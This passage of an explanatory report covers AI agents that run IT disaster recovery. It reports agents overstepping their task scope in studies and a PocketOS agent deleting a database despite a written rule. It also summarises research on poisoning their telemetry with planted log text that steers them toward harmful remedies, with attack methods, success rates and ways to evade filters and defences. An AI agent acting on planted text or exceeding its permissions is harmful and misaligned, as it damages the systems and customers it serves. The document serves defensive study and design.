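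An attacker can also plant false evidence, such as a log entry claiming that checkout errors began when a storage unit failed and that moving to the standby fixes them. An agent that has to find a cause and a remedy is looking for this kind of statement. If it relies on the entry, it is still following the operator's instructions, but with false information. A filter that looks for commands will probably miss the entry because it resembles an ordinary engineer's note. Someone has to check the storage unit to discover that the claim is false.

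In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini log entries that recorded attacks and asked it to label them. Direct orders to ignore its instructions never made it label an attack as harmless. A fake note from a security administrator saying that the entry was approved worked 68% of the time.

### The "AI Oops" study

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an outsider could use false telemetry to make AIOps (AI for IT operations) agents act against the systems they manage. The attacker in the study knows nothing about the system's inner workings and can only use its public website.

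The attack software explores the site and sends many faulty requests, putting the planted text in every field a visitor can fill in. On one test application, 120 requests left 29 log entries or other records containing the text. The requests also cause a burst of errors, which triggers an alert and starts the agent. The attacker can therefore choose when the investigation begins and supply symptoms that match the false explanation. The mistaken tickets in FaulT-Bench, by contrast, were about healthy networks that showed no such symptoms.

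The planted text gives a false cause for the errors and a remedy that weakens the system. The team used three remedies: installing software from a source the attacker controls, returning to an older version with a known security hole, and relaxing a security setting.

In the peer-reviewed version, published in 2026, Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 attacks on three demonstration applications: a social network, a shop and a hotel-booking system. None of the applications had a fault. They tested two kinds of agent, each with both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI. The agents chose the attacker's remedy in about 90% of runs (96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1). The attacks succeeded least often on the hotel system, at 82%, because only the requested web addresses reached its telemetry and the encoding of those addresses garbled the attacker's text.

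An attack counted as successful if the agent's answer matched the attacker's remedy, even though an engineer might have rejected that answer in practice. But the false explanations often included true details that the agents had added themselves, such as the exact version of the web server. An engineer who checked the version and found it correct might then trust the rest.

The team also tried ten standard injections that gave the agent direct orders. None of them worked, even on the combination of application, agent and model that had been easiest to attack, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of the runs. An operator who had tested an agent only with well-known injections would have concluded that it was safe. Among the filters, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed every false explanation, and a research detector called DataSentinel missed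 85%.

### Newer models and planted commands

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models in April 2026, including some newer than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old. He planted 32 harmful commands in realistic cloud logs and error reports, and tested each model five times on each command. The test program intercepted every command before it could do damage.

When the prompt allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 54% and GPT-4o in 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Whether a model obeyed also depended heavily on how the command was disguised. GPT-4o refused a command with a crude "override" label all five times but obeyed one that cited an invented company procedure all five times.

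Sonnet's zero overstates how well it resisted the attacks, because in 19% of the attack runs it issued some other command that Shah's software classed as dangerous. It issued none in 50 runs on harmless logs, so the planted text seems to have affected its behaviour even though it often recognised the attack. The software used simple text patterns that Shah hadn't validated, so some of the commands it flagged may have been ordinary investigation.

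The filters failed here too. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 texts inside the logs and Google's caught none, although both caught the same texts when Shah removed the surrounding log format. Telling the agents to report their findings and not carry out any fixes worked much better, cutting the rate at which they obeyed the texts to below 2% for every model except Llama, which still obeyed in 30% of runs. But a company can't give that instruction to an agent it wants to perform a recovery.

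### NetInjectBench

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, July 2026) extends the study of these attacks to network operations with a benchmark of 130 scenarios. In each one, an agent receives an operator's task and text such as an alert, a ticket or a runbook page, then picks one of six simulated tools. The tools can fetch logs, read measurements, search runbooks, display the network's layout, open a ticket or change a configuration.

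Forty scenarios are routine work and ten are configuration changes with genuine approval. Another 40 contain crude attacks, such as an order to skip approval, and the last 40 contain plausible ones, such as a claim that a manager has already approved the change. The team ran three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which gave 240 attack runs without any defence. The agents took an unsafe action in 67.5% of the runs with crude attacks and 97.5% of those with plausible ones, or 82.5% overall.

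The table compares this with six defences. An action counts as useful if it is a sensible response to the operator's task.

| Defence | Unsafe actions under attack | Useful actions under attack | Useful actions in routine work | Useful actions on approved changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 16.7% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Safety rules in the prompt | 25.6% | 72.7% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Safety rules, repeated after the outside text | 21.7% | 75.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
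| Markers around the outside text | 18.3% | 77.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Second call to the model, without the outside text | 10.0% | 84.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ban on configuration changes | 5.0% | 94.2% | 96.7% | 0% |
| Check against approval records | 0% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 100% |

Prompt rules helped some models far more than others, reducing Llama's rate of unsafe actions from 59% to 4% but leaving Qwen's at 64%. The ban on configuration changes stopped most attacks, but it also blocked every legitimate change, which would rule out most disaster recovery. It did not stop the 12 runs in which the attacker wanted the layout of the network, since reading the layout requires no configuration change.

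The last defence is a small program that compares the proposed change with the company's approval record. The record must show that the change was approved, and the tool, device and exact wording must match. The record must also include a change number, and the current time must be within the agreed window. A claim of approval in a ticket has no effect because the program doesn't read tickets.

The result of zero unsafe actions in 240 runs is limited evidence of safety. No attack scenario had a valid approval record, so the program could not have let an unapproved change through as long as it worked as written. Shayoni and colleagues give an upper limit of 1.58% for the true rate, but they assume that attackers can't alter the records. The other figures may not apply to larger models, some of which did much better in LogJack. I expect the ranking of the defences to hold up better than the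 percentages.

The approval check would also block a real recovery, because nobody at the ticket company files a change request for a storage failure at 09:04. To prevent this, the company would have to approve the failover in advance, on conditions that a program can check from trustworthy measurements.

### What an attacker could gain from a failover

None of these experiments included a failover between sites, but the same methods could serve at least three aims.

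An attacker might want to cause a needless failover, which could disrupt the ticket company for a day if it went badly. The attacker could flood the website with faulty requests and leave text in the logs naming the storage unit as the cause. This takes very little effort, and the attacker can repeat it after every failback.

Another attacker might want to **suppress a failover**, perhaps to prolong damage already under way, and would plant text attributing the alarms to scheduled maintenance. Even without an attacker, Optus's and Nokia's engineers failed to follow up real alerts during an upgrade. Summaries are a particular risk because managers may base decisions on them without opening the log. When Pandey and Bhujang had GPT-4o mini summarise malicious entries, text that imitated the log's format made it omit or play down the attack 96% of the time. Even with their strongest defence,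 it did so 38% of the time.

The third aim is to cause a **move to a weaker site**. A standby that normally serves no customers may run older software, and few people may be watching it. An attacker who knows a security hole in the older version would benefit even if the agent carried out the move perfectly. In the "AI Oops" study, returning to an older version was the most successful of the three remedies, at 93%.

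### Cleaning telemetry by its structure

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence called AIOpsShield, which removes visitors' text before the agent can read it. The operator first sends a harmless marker word through every input on its own website, then searches the telemetry for it to find where outsiders can write. Software generates a template for each entry that contains the marker, and from then on replaces the visitor's part with a label, such as "User#12" for a username. The same username always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused 500 errors. Engineers can still read the original log.

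With AIOpsShield, every repeated attack failed. Normal performance fell only slightly, from 18 of 36 runs solved to 17 for an agent with GPT-4.1. RSAC, where most of the team work, gives this as evidence that agents don't need visitors' text. The test is rather narrow for that conclusion. The 12 tasks involve only two kinds of fault, and the agent failed five of the tasks every time even without cleaning, so those tasks couldn't show any loss. Some faults also depend on what a customer typed. If the ticket shop crashes on surnames with an apostrophe, an agent reading a cleaned log won't see the apostrophe.

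Cleaning works on text in known places. It does little to protect tickets, because the outsider's text is the whole message and is sometimes the first evidence of a gray failure. It also doesn't change the number of errors, so an attacker who sends 10,000 faulty requests still produces a real spike on the graph.

### Confirming from a source the attacker can't influence

For decisions as costly as a failover, the company needs evidence that an outsider can't produce. The failed test purchase used earlier may not qualify. It raised the probability of a real disaster from 7% to 88%, on the assumption that it appears in only 1% of false alarms. Now suppose that attackers cause one false alarm in ten, and that they can always make the purchase fail by flooding the shop with traffic. The purchase then fails in this share of false alarms:

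0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

The same failed purchase now raises the probability only to about 40%, well below the 75% threshold. Attackers need to cause only a few of the false alarms to make a signal unreliable, even if it was reliable when false alarms happened only by accident.

The storage unit's own error counters are better evidence, if the agent reads them over a separate management network. A visitor to the website can flood the shop but can't easily make a healthy disk report read errors. If the whole site stops responding, the agent can't read the counters, and the company has to fall back on the majority vote between sites. The vote includes no text from outsiders, but a flood big enough to block the links between the sites could still affect it.

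Text written by outsiders may therefore prompt the agent to investigate, but it should never be enough to start a failover or close an alarm.

### Confining the agent's actions

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to respond to security alerts without letting the model write commands. The model picks an action from a short list, such as blocking an address or stopping a program, and supplies the target. Ordinary software checks that the target has the right form and then builds the command from a template. The system therefore rejects a command that an attacker has planted in a log.

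The model can still choose the wrong action or target. In a live test with three kinds of simulated break-in, a 14-billion-parameter model handled one correctly. In the second, it chose the right action but took the target from the wrong field, and the form check would have stopped that command. In the third, it chose to block an address when it should have disabled a user's account. The action was permitted and the target was valid, so only the requirement for manual approval stopped it. In disaster recovery, a needless failover would pass both checks too, because "fail over to the standby" would be on the list of permitted actions and "standby" would be a valid target.

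The team also put a language-model filter in front of the system. It caught 94.5% of 200 attacks, compared with 25% for the bare model, and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. But the attacks came from collections of harmful requests, not false explanations of faults, so the catch rate may not apply to the attacks in the "AI Oops" study. The filter also raised the median delay from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. Twenty such calls in a row would take an agent 4 minutes and 43 seconds, almost all of the five minutes the ticket company has before the switch.

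### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests used attacks that were not designed to beat the defence being tested. Real attackers can study a defence and try again. Shah cites an experiment by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defences tested. Pasquini and colleagues call protection against such attackers an open problem.

Repetition alone is a serious threat. The second model call in NetInjectBench stopped about 90% of attempts. If a defence stops 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

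An attacker who knew that a company used AIOpsShield would look for a field without a template, perhaps in a feature added since the company's last scan. The company has the advantage of knowing its own software, but it would have to repeat the scan with every release. Neither AIOpsShield nor the approval check is meant to withstand a stronger attacker who could alter the approval records or one of the agent's tools.

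Attacks spread over several steps are also largely untested. NetInjectBench stops after the agent's first action, so it can't test cases where a harmless search returns a planted page that affects a later action. The filter that Koutidis and colleagues tested examines each request separately, so it might miss a false story split across several log lines.

An attacker may be able to trigger a failover without planting text in the logs, by flooding the system with real traffic. The logs will accurately record the resulting errors and delays. A fixed rule that fails over when the error rate is high would make the same mistake as the agent. Removing text from the logs wouldn't help the rule or the agent, but checking the storage unit would.

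## Human approval and what the rules require

To guard against wrong diagnoses, broad permissions or planted log entries, an operator can require a person to approve each failover. This makes the agent safer only if that person can recognise a bad proposal in the time available, and the evidence from the cases described so far is mixed. In the live test by Koutidis and colleagues, only the need for manual approval stopped an action that was permitted but wrong. At Amazon's online shop, an engineer who had the final decision followed an AI tool's inaccurate advice.

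### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) studied the same arrangement in process plants and aircraft, where people watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. People therefore get the hardest cases, with less practice than before because the machine does the routine work.

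An operator who once ran a plant well by hand can lose that skill after years of monitoring automatic controls. Operators also recall knowledge less well when they rarely use it, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would not have those skills.

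The ticket company's engineer could diagnose the storage fault in twenty minutes because she had worked through many smaller faults. If an agent handles the smaller faults for five years, her successor may have to diagnose a fault unaided for the first time when the agent can't reach its model.

Checking a machine's decisions is also hard. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone woken by an alert hasn't had that preparation. The company installs the machine because it decides faster and considers more data than a person can, then asks a person to check its decisions as it makes them, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". A reviewer who can't follow the machine's reasoning can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

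A more accurate agent can make human review less reliable. Suppose an agent sends an engineer one approval request a week and is right 98% of the time. She will see about one wrong request a year, and by then she may approve it out of habit. Psychologists call this overreliance on a machine's output automation bias. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

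Her paper is mostly argument, with little data. A review about 30 years later, *The ironies of automation*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. It added an irony from cloud computing, where cheap resources can make systems less dependable when developers bypass company procedures.

### What improves and what worsens with more automation

In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. They divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Automation ranked higher if it covered later stages or did more within a stage. For each experiment, they used Kendall's tau to compare this ranking with a ranking of the results. Tau is 1 if the result rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if the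 two are unrelated.

| Measure | Average tau | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | −0.34 | 9 |
| People's awareness of the situation | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 | 12 |

More automation improved routine work and may have made it feel easier, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance. But people understood the situation less well and did worse when they had to take over.

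The trade-off was sharper in six studies that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also helped to choose the action. Tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, but the second figure seems to come from only two of the studies, since the other four report no result for taking over manually. An agent that recommends a failover is helping to choose the action, even if a person triggers the failover.

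Most of the participants were students, and only three of the 18 studies used experts. The rankings also ignore how large each effect was. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, doubt that such experimental data can predict how people will perform with a complex system. Taking over from a broken machine is also a different task from rejecting its bad advice. The direction of the findings fits Bainbridge's argument, but an operator shouldn't use the numbers to predict how its own engineers will perform.

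Recent evidence from network operations is mostly about speed. Alibaba's engineers found root causes faster with BiAn's ranked lists, but the time saved doesn't show how often they accepted a list with the wrong device at the top. To find out, an operator would have to give engineers both right and wrong proposals under realistic time pressure and count how many wrong ones they rejected.

The ticket company can at least work out how reliably its engineer would need to reject false alarms. With Claude Code's 11% error rate on well-written tickets, about ten alarms a year would pass the agent's screening, four of them real and about six false. If she approved all four real ones, she would have to reject more than three-quarters of the false ones for at least 75% of the approved failovers to be justified. If she rejected only half of the false ones, that share would be 58%.

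Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

### One approval request at 3 a.m.

Suppose the ticket company's storage fails at 03:04, when the shop receives about 20 orders a minute instead of 200. The monitoring software raises an alert at 03:05, and the agent finishes investigating at 03:07. Two minutes is optimistic, since agents in the earlier tests often took about six.

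The 15-minute RTO runs out at 03:19. The failover takes ten minutes and an automated test purchase takes one, so the failover must start by 03:08. The engineer has one minute to wake up, log in, read the request and decide.

A poor request would read "Primary storage failed, 93% confidence. Approve failover?" The engineer could accept it on trust or start her own diagnosis, which took twenty minutes last time. An engineer who can only say yes delays the failover without making it safer. Bainbridge points out that there is no use in having a person merely pass on a computer's instructions, because the computer could operate a switch directly, which would be more reliable.

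A useful request would contain more:

| What she must see | In this case |
|---|---|
| The harm | No completed orders since 03:04 |
| Evidence for the cause | Read errors on the storage unit's own counters, with a link to the live reading, and a failed test purchase from another city |
| What might contradict it | A software release went out at 02:45, and the agent has read its notes but not tried undoing it |
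| Alternatives | Undo the release, wait for a technician, or send only timetable readers to the standby |
| Expected data loss | About 80 orders, because the last copy dates from 03:00 |
| The way back | Easy to cancel until the standby takes its first customer order, then a planned failback days later |
| The deadline | Start by 03:08 to meet the RTO. If nobody answers by 03:17, the failover starts without approval |

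The live counters let her test the diagnosis without repeating the investigation. If they show no errors, the storage theory is probably wrong, however convincing the summary is. Ordinary software should read the counters directly from the storage unit, because a model that has read a planted log entry might misreport them. She should also be able to look up the newest order at the standby to confirm the expected data loss.

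The table also lists alternatives because of what happened when automation began to choose the action. The company could also show her the evidence and the options without recommending one, so that she has to choose for herself. This would take longer, and the 18 experiments do not establish whether it would help with a failover.

Suppose she needs four minutes to reach her laptop and six to read the request and check two readings. The failover then starts at 03:17 and the test purchase ends at 03:28, nine minutes past the RTO. If she first spent the 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge's operators took to get a feel for the plant, recovery would take 39 to 54 minutes.

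At that hour, waiting ten minutes for her costs the company about 200 orders, or $400, a tenth of the cost at midday. The company could therefore set an RTO of 30 minutes for the night, which would give her time to review the decision properly. If the business needs 15 minutes at all hours, only one minute is left for review, which is too short, and the company has to approve the failover in advance on stated conditions.

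Either way, the engineer needs practice. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift or, if that is impractical, training them on a simulator with rare events that only the trainer knows about. The ticket company could have its engineers diagnose some minor incidents without the agent. It could also include wrong proposals in its drills. Bainbridge advises against artificially raising a live system's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system.

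### When asking costs more than a mistake

Some actions cost so little to reverse that requiring approval does more harm than good. Suppose one of the ticket company's eight application servers starts failing every order at midday. Each server handles 25 orders a minute, so waiting ten minutes for approval loses 250 orders, or $500. A restart takes half a minute, so restarting a healthy server by mistake loses about 12 orders, or $25. Under the decision rule used earlier, the agent should restart the server without approval when the chance that a restart will help is above 25 ÷ 525, or about 5%.

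Bainbridge accepted the same point. She thought a plant should shut down automatically if that is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she considered a reliable automatic response necessary whatever it cost. In her view, the plant should not be built if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

The argument for skipping approval of reversible actions fails if an action only looks reversible. GitHub's software moved databases across the country within a minute, but moving them back took most of a day. An operator should test the reversal before removing the approval step. It should also count the actions, because twenty restarts in a row can cause an outage even if each is harmless alone.

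A phone company may have a legal reason not to wait for human approval. Australia's rules on emergency calls, which ACMA accuses Optus Mobile of breaching, apply whether a person, a script or an agent runs the network. If emergency calls kept failing for ten minutes because of an approval process, a regulator could include that process in its case against the company.

### Is a failover agent high-risk under the EU AI Act?

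The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists uses that can put a system in this class, including use as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, the Act includes these components because their failure may endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic activity.

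These duties do not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. The law moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AKOS, Slovenia's telecoms regulator, confirms the new date in its summary, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. High-risk AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

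In May 2026 the EU's executive published the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out three conditions, all of which must hold for infrastructure:

- The AI system's provider intends it to serve as a safety component.
- Its intended use is in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or a utility that provides water, gas, heat or power.
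- The authorities have designated the operator as a critical entity under a separate EU law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

The draft defines a safety component as one that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would lead to physical harm or property damage. AI that only improves performance, efficiency or cost doesn't qualify, and neither does AI used solely for cybersecurity.

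The table shows roughly how the draft applies to the agents discussed here. The first two rows follow the draft's examples, and the last two are inferences from its definition.

| What the agent does | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Manages trouble tickets or predicts network load | Not high-risk | Improves service quality |
| Controls the fire alarms in a critical entity's cloud data centre | High-risk | Directly prevents physical damage |
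| Moves the ticket company's shop to its standby | Not high-risk | The shop is not listed infrastructure, and nothing physical is at stake |
| Moves a critical entity's emergency-call system to a standby | Unclear | Protects callers' lives but not the physical network |

The last case is harder to classify. Under the narrow definition, the agent would fall outside the class because a failed failover leaves the phone masts and cables undamaged. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the consequences of a malfunction can also make an AI system a safety component, whatever its stated purpose. People can die when emergency calls fail, as the Optus outage showed. The 2026 amendment also changed the definition of a safety component, according to Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*.

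The draft's examples don't settle the matter, and they treat similar work differently in different industries. They class AI that looks for anomalies in an electricity grid's data to monitor functions such as load distribution and shutdown procedures as high-risk, but not AI that optimises networks in digital infrastructure. A telecom agent that detects a fault and moves the service to another site seems closer to the grid example in what it does, but to the network example in what it protects. For products such as machines, which fall under a different part of the Act, Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) reports that detecting abnormal behaviour and bringing a machine to a safe stop both count as safety functions.

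One example suggests that independent safeguards help an operator argue that its AI is not high-risk. In that example, AI that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline is not high-risk if the existing safety systems keep working independently of it. A phone company could make the same argument if fixed rules would divert emergency calls even without the agent.

A high-risk system stays high-risk even if a human approves its actions. Cuatrecasas reports that the draft classifies a system by its intended purpose, and that a specific recommendation goes beyond the preparatory work the Act exempts. An operator therefore can't avoid the duties for high-risk systems by having an engineer confirm every failover.

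The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page still described them as a draft in September 2026.

According to McCann FitzGerald, operators need not tell an AI supplier that they are critical entities, though they can use their purchasing documents to require compliance with the high-risk rules. A company that sells failover agents may therefore not know which customers would make its product high-risk.

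According to the firm, the Act also does not cover high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly. It adds that systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Operators may replace an agent's language model several times a year. It is an open question whether a new model counts as a significant design change, which would end an older agent's exemption.

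### What Article 14 requires

If a failover agent is high-risk, Article 14 of the Act requires its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The design must enable them to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice abnormal behaviour, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

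Article 14 requires oversight measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, but it does not require a person to approve every action. An agent that starts a failover because nobody answered a request for approval might therefore comply, provided that someone competent can stop it. An approval button might not be enough if the engineer has one minute to decide and no evidence to look at.

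Stopping an agent "in a safe state" during a failover takes careful design. If the ticket company's engineer stops the agent after it has blocked orders at the primary but before it has opened the standby, neither site sells tickets. If she stops it after customers have started buying at the standby, reopening the primary causes split brain. The company should decide for each step whether "stop" means reversing the failover, pausing it or finishing it.

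### Advice from governments and industry

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight agencies from the United States and six other countries jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance is stricter than the AI Act on language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. Its reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information.

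The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. If the AI only makes recommendations, these can go through the operator's existing process for approving changes. Operators should also:

- be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control
- compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults
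- record the AI's actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines

Like Bainbridge, the guidance identifies lost skills as a risk. It recommends training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor. It also claims that keeping people in the loop maintains their training. This is plausible if they make real decisions, but Bainbridge's argument gives little reason to think it would work for people who only press "approve".

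The guidance is voluntary, as its disclaimer says, so an auditor couldn't cite it as a legal duty. It also applies only partly to failover agents, because by "safety" it means physical safety, and its examples of operational technology include building management and fire control systems. It clearly covers an agent that runs a data centre's cooling or fire system, but not one that moves a database to another city, unless the database controls something physical. A telecom operator can still use its advice.

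A July text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) also encourages critical entities to go beyond protecting their infrastructure and keep their essential services running. Failover agents do this, although the draft AI guidelines define safety by physical damage. The advice carries no penalty, but the EU's NIS2 Directive, which member states apply through national law, requires many cloud and telecom companies to plan for backups and disaster recovery whether or not they use AI.

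Telecom operators are also setting up a voluntary scheme. In October 2026 TM Forum announced a certification for trustworthy AI with ten founding operators, according to TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing*. Certified operators will have to produce evidence that their controls work, which many operators would struggle to do today. In a survey by TM Forum and IBM, 72% of communication providers believed their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could support that belief with evidence.

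Guy Lupo, who leads this work at TM Forum, says that logs alone are not enough and that operators must be able to reconstruct a decision afterwards. For the failover at the ticket company, the record would have to include the engineer's approval, the evidence and alternatives on her screen, and how long she had to read them.

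## Setting limits on what an agent may do

An engineer with one minute to judge an agent's proposal will sometimes approve a bad one. The operator therefore needs limits that apply even when nobody catches the mistake, and needs more of them when the agent may do more without asking.

### The autonomy ladder

Bilal and colleagues classify agents by the tools they have and the checks they can't avoid. Level k of their ladder has three parts:

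A_k = (read tools, write tools, gates)

Read tools show the state of the system, and write tools can change it. A gate is a check outside the model that an action must pass before it takes effect. (TM Forum's levels, by contrast, describe only who does each job.)

| Level | Read tools | Write tools | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only assistant | Search and summaries of logs and documents | None | It must cite its sources and stay within a query limit |
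| Analyst | The same, plus diagnostic tools such as dependency maps | None | It must cite tool results and hand over to a person when unsure |
| Planner-executor | The same | It drafts changes and carries out a few approved kinds | Policy and network checks, approval, gradual rollout, a rollback plan |
| Closed-loop controller | The same, running continuously | A small set of actions, without waiting for a person | Strict limits on each action, automatic rollback, regular audits |

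BiAn is an analyst because it gives Alibaba's engineers a ranked list of suspect devices. An agent that could trigger the ticket company's failover by itself would be a closed-loop controller, even if it could do nothing else. Bilal and colleagues want agents at this top level to have a very narrow range of actions, because no person reviews each action.

The review covers 13 operational systems: one read-only assistant, seven analysts, five planner-executors and no closed-loop controllers. Researchers tested four of the five planner-executors only in controlled settings. In one study, they gave a GPT-4 agent 150 Linux administration tasks in an isolated test environment. No study tested a system through the whole chain of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback (returning the system to its state before the change). The sample is small, and the review would miss any agent that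 a company uses internally and has never described.

The agent, the independent check and the rollback need to be tested together as well as separately, because they can fail together. Suppose 40% of an agent's proposals are wrong, the check misses one wrong proposal in ten, and rollback fails one time in ten. If these failures are independent, 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.4% of proposals do lasting damage. But if the check and the rollback rely on the same faulty health measurement, a wrong proposal that gets past the check won't trigger the rollback either, and the share rises to 4%. Testing the check and the rollback separately could give the same results in both cases.

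### Why the limits can't be in the prompt

Permissions limit an agent more reliably than written instructions do. If the agent's login lacks the permission a command needs, the command fails whatever the model writes. A written rule only makes a forbidden action less likely. PocketOS's agent had a written rule against destructive commands and deleted the database anyway.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents go too far when an instruction is harmless but vague. They wrote 69 tasks from the everyday work of running software, such as restarting a test deployment, and worded each in 32 ways. The versions differ in how clearly they state the intended action, how exactly they identify its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared live system. The correct action is the same in every version. Software compared the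 system's state before and after each run and counted an overstep if the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task required.

The team tested five combinations of an agent (Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode) and a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini or DeepSeek-v4). The agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they changed something, and in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the higher range as a share of all runs, and Fu and colleagues repeat the mistake.

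Vagueness about the target caused the most harm. Among runs in which the agents acted, the share that hit a wrong target rose from 9.6% when the instruction identified the target uniquely to 75.1% with the vaguest wording. Even with a uniquely named target, the agents did more than necessary in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted.

The agents acted in 64.0% of runs when a mistake would spread through a shared system, almost as often as when it would stay contained (65.5%). An operator therefore can't rely on an agent to be more careful when an action has a larger blast radius, meaning it could harm more of the service or more users.

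Agents exceeded the necessary scope more often on the tasks most like disaster recovery than on most others. On deployment and traffic control, they did so in 59.8% of runs, compared with at most 37.6% on tasks outside live operations. Ji and colleagues explain that routing and similar mechanisms are shared, so an edit meant for one server can change the whole service. On infrastructure and monitoring, the rate was 77.2%, but it is based on few tasks (seven by one count in the paper, three by another).

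The team turned off all requests for confirmation, simulated the heavier tools and accepted only one correct action per task. Other models may overstep less. The team also made the instructions vague on purpose, but an alarm is vaguer than most of them because it names no action.

Agents sometimes ask questions when they are unsure, and the surrounding software affects how often. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs inside Codex but in only 10.5% inside OpenCode. At night there may be nobody to answer, so Ji and colleagues also recommend enforcing limits below the agent, for example in the operating system, which can block a destructive command regardless of why the model issued it. Bilal and colleagues likewise want each organisation to classify its actions as low or high risk in an enforced policy, "not left to prompt text".

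### Credentials, runbooks and backups

The ticket company should give its agent its own login, which can read telemetry but not change anything. A separate control program with no language model holds the login that can make changes. The agent sends requests to this program, which applies the gates and then carries out or rejects each request. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer who used it, so nothing checked its decision before it carried out the deletion.

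To prevent what happened at PocketOS, a company has to keep tokens out of every file its agent can read, and limit what each token permits so that a stolen one is of little use. A narrow permission specifies an action, an object and the circumstances, such as restarting application server 3 at the primary site before 09:20. It should never include the power to grant permissions, because the agent could then remove its own limits.

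Fu and colleagues set up Incident-Arena in much this way. The agent reads measurements and logs through a read-only interface and has no general login to the cluster of machines. In the strictest of three setups, it can use only a few specific tools for diagnosis and repair. Agents still repaired many faults, so this kind of work is possible with narrow access.

The control program should accept only a fixed list of parameterized runbooks, which are scripts with blanks for the agent to fill in. "Restart server _" takes a number from 1 to 8, "send _% of timetable readers to the standby" takes a number up to 5, and "fail over" has no blanks. The agent can't pass on a command planted in a log, because no blank accepts a command. The control program also enforces the order of the steps, which prevents the outdated runbook's mistake of opening the standby before blocking the primary.

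A short list of permitted actions isn't necessarily safe. Koutidis and colleagues allow their model six kinds of action, including deleting a file. A list also can't cover faults that nobody foresaw, so the agent has to hand those over to an engineer. This limitation may matter less than it seems to, because in R2Act, models that had diagnosed a fault correctly chose a valid repair about as often as a fixed table did.

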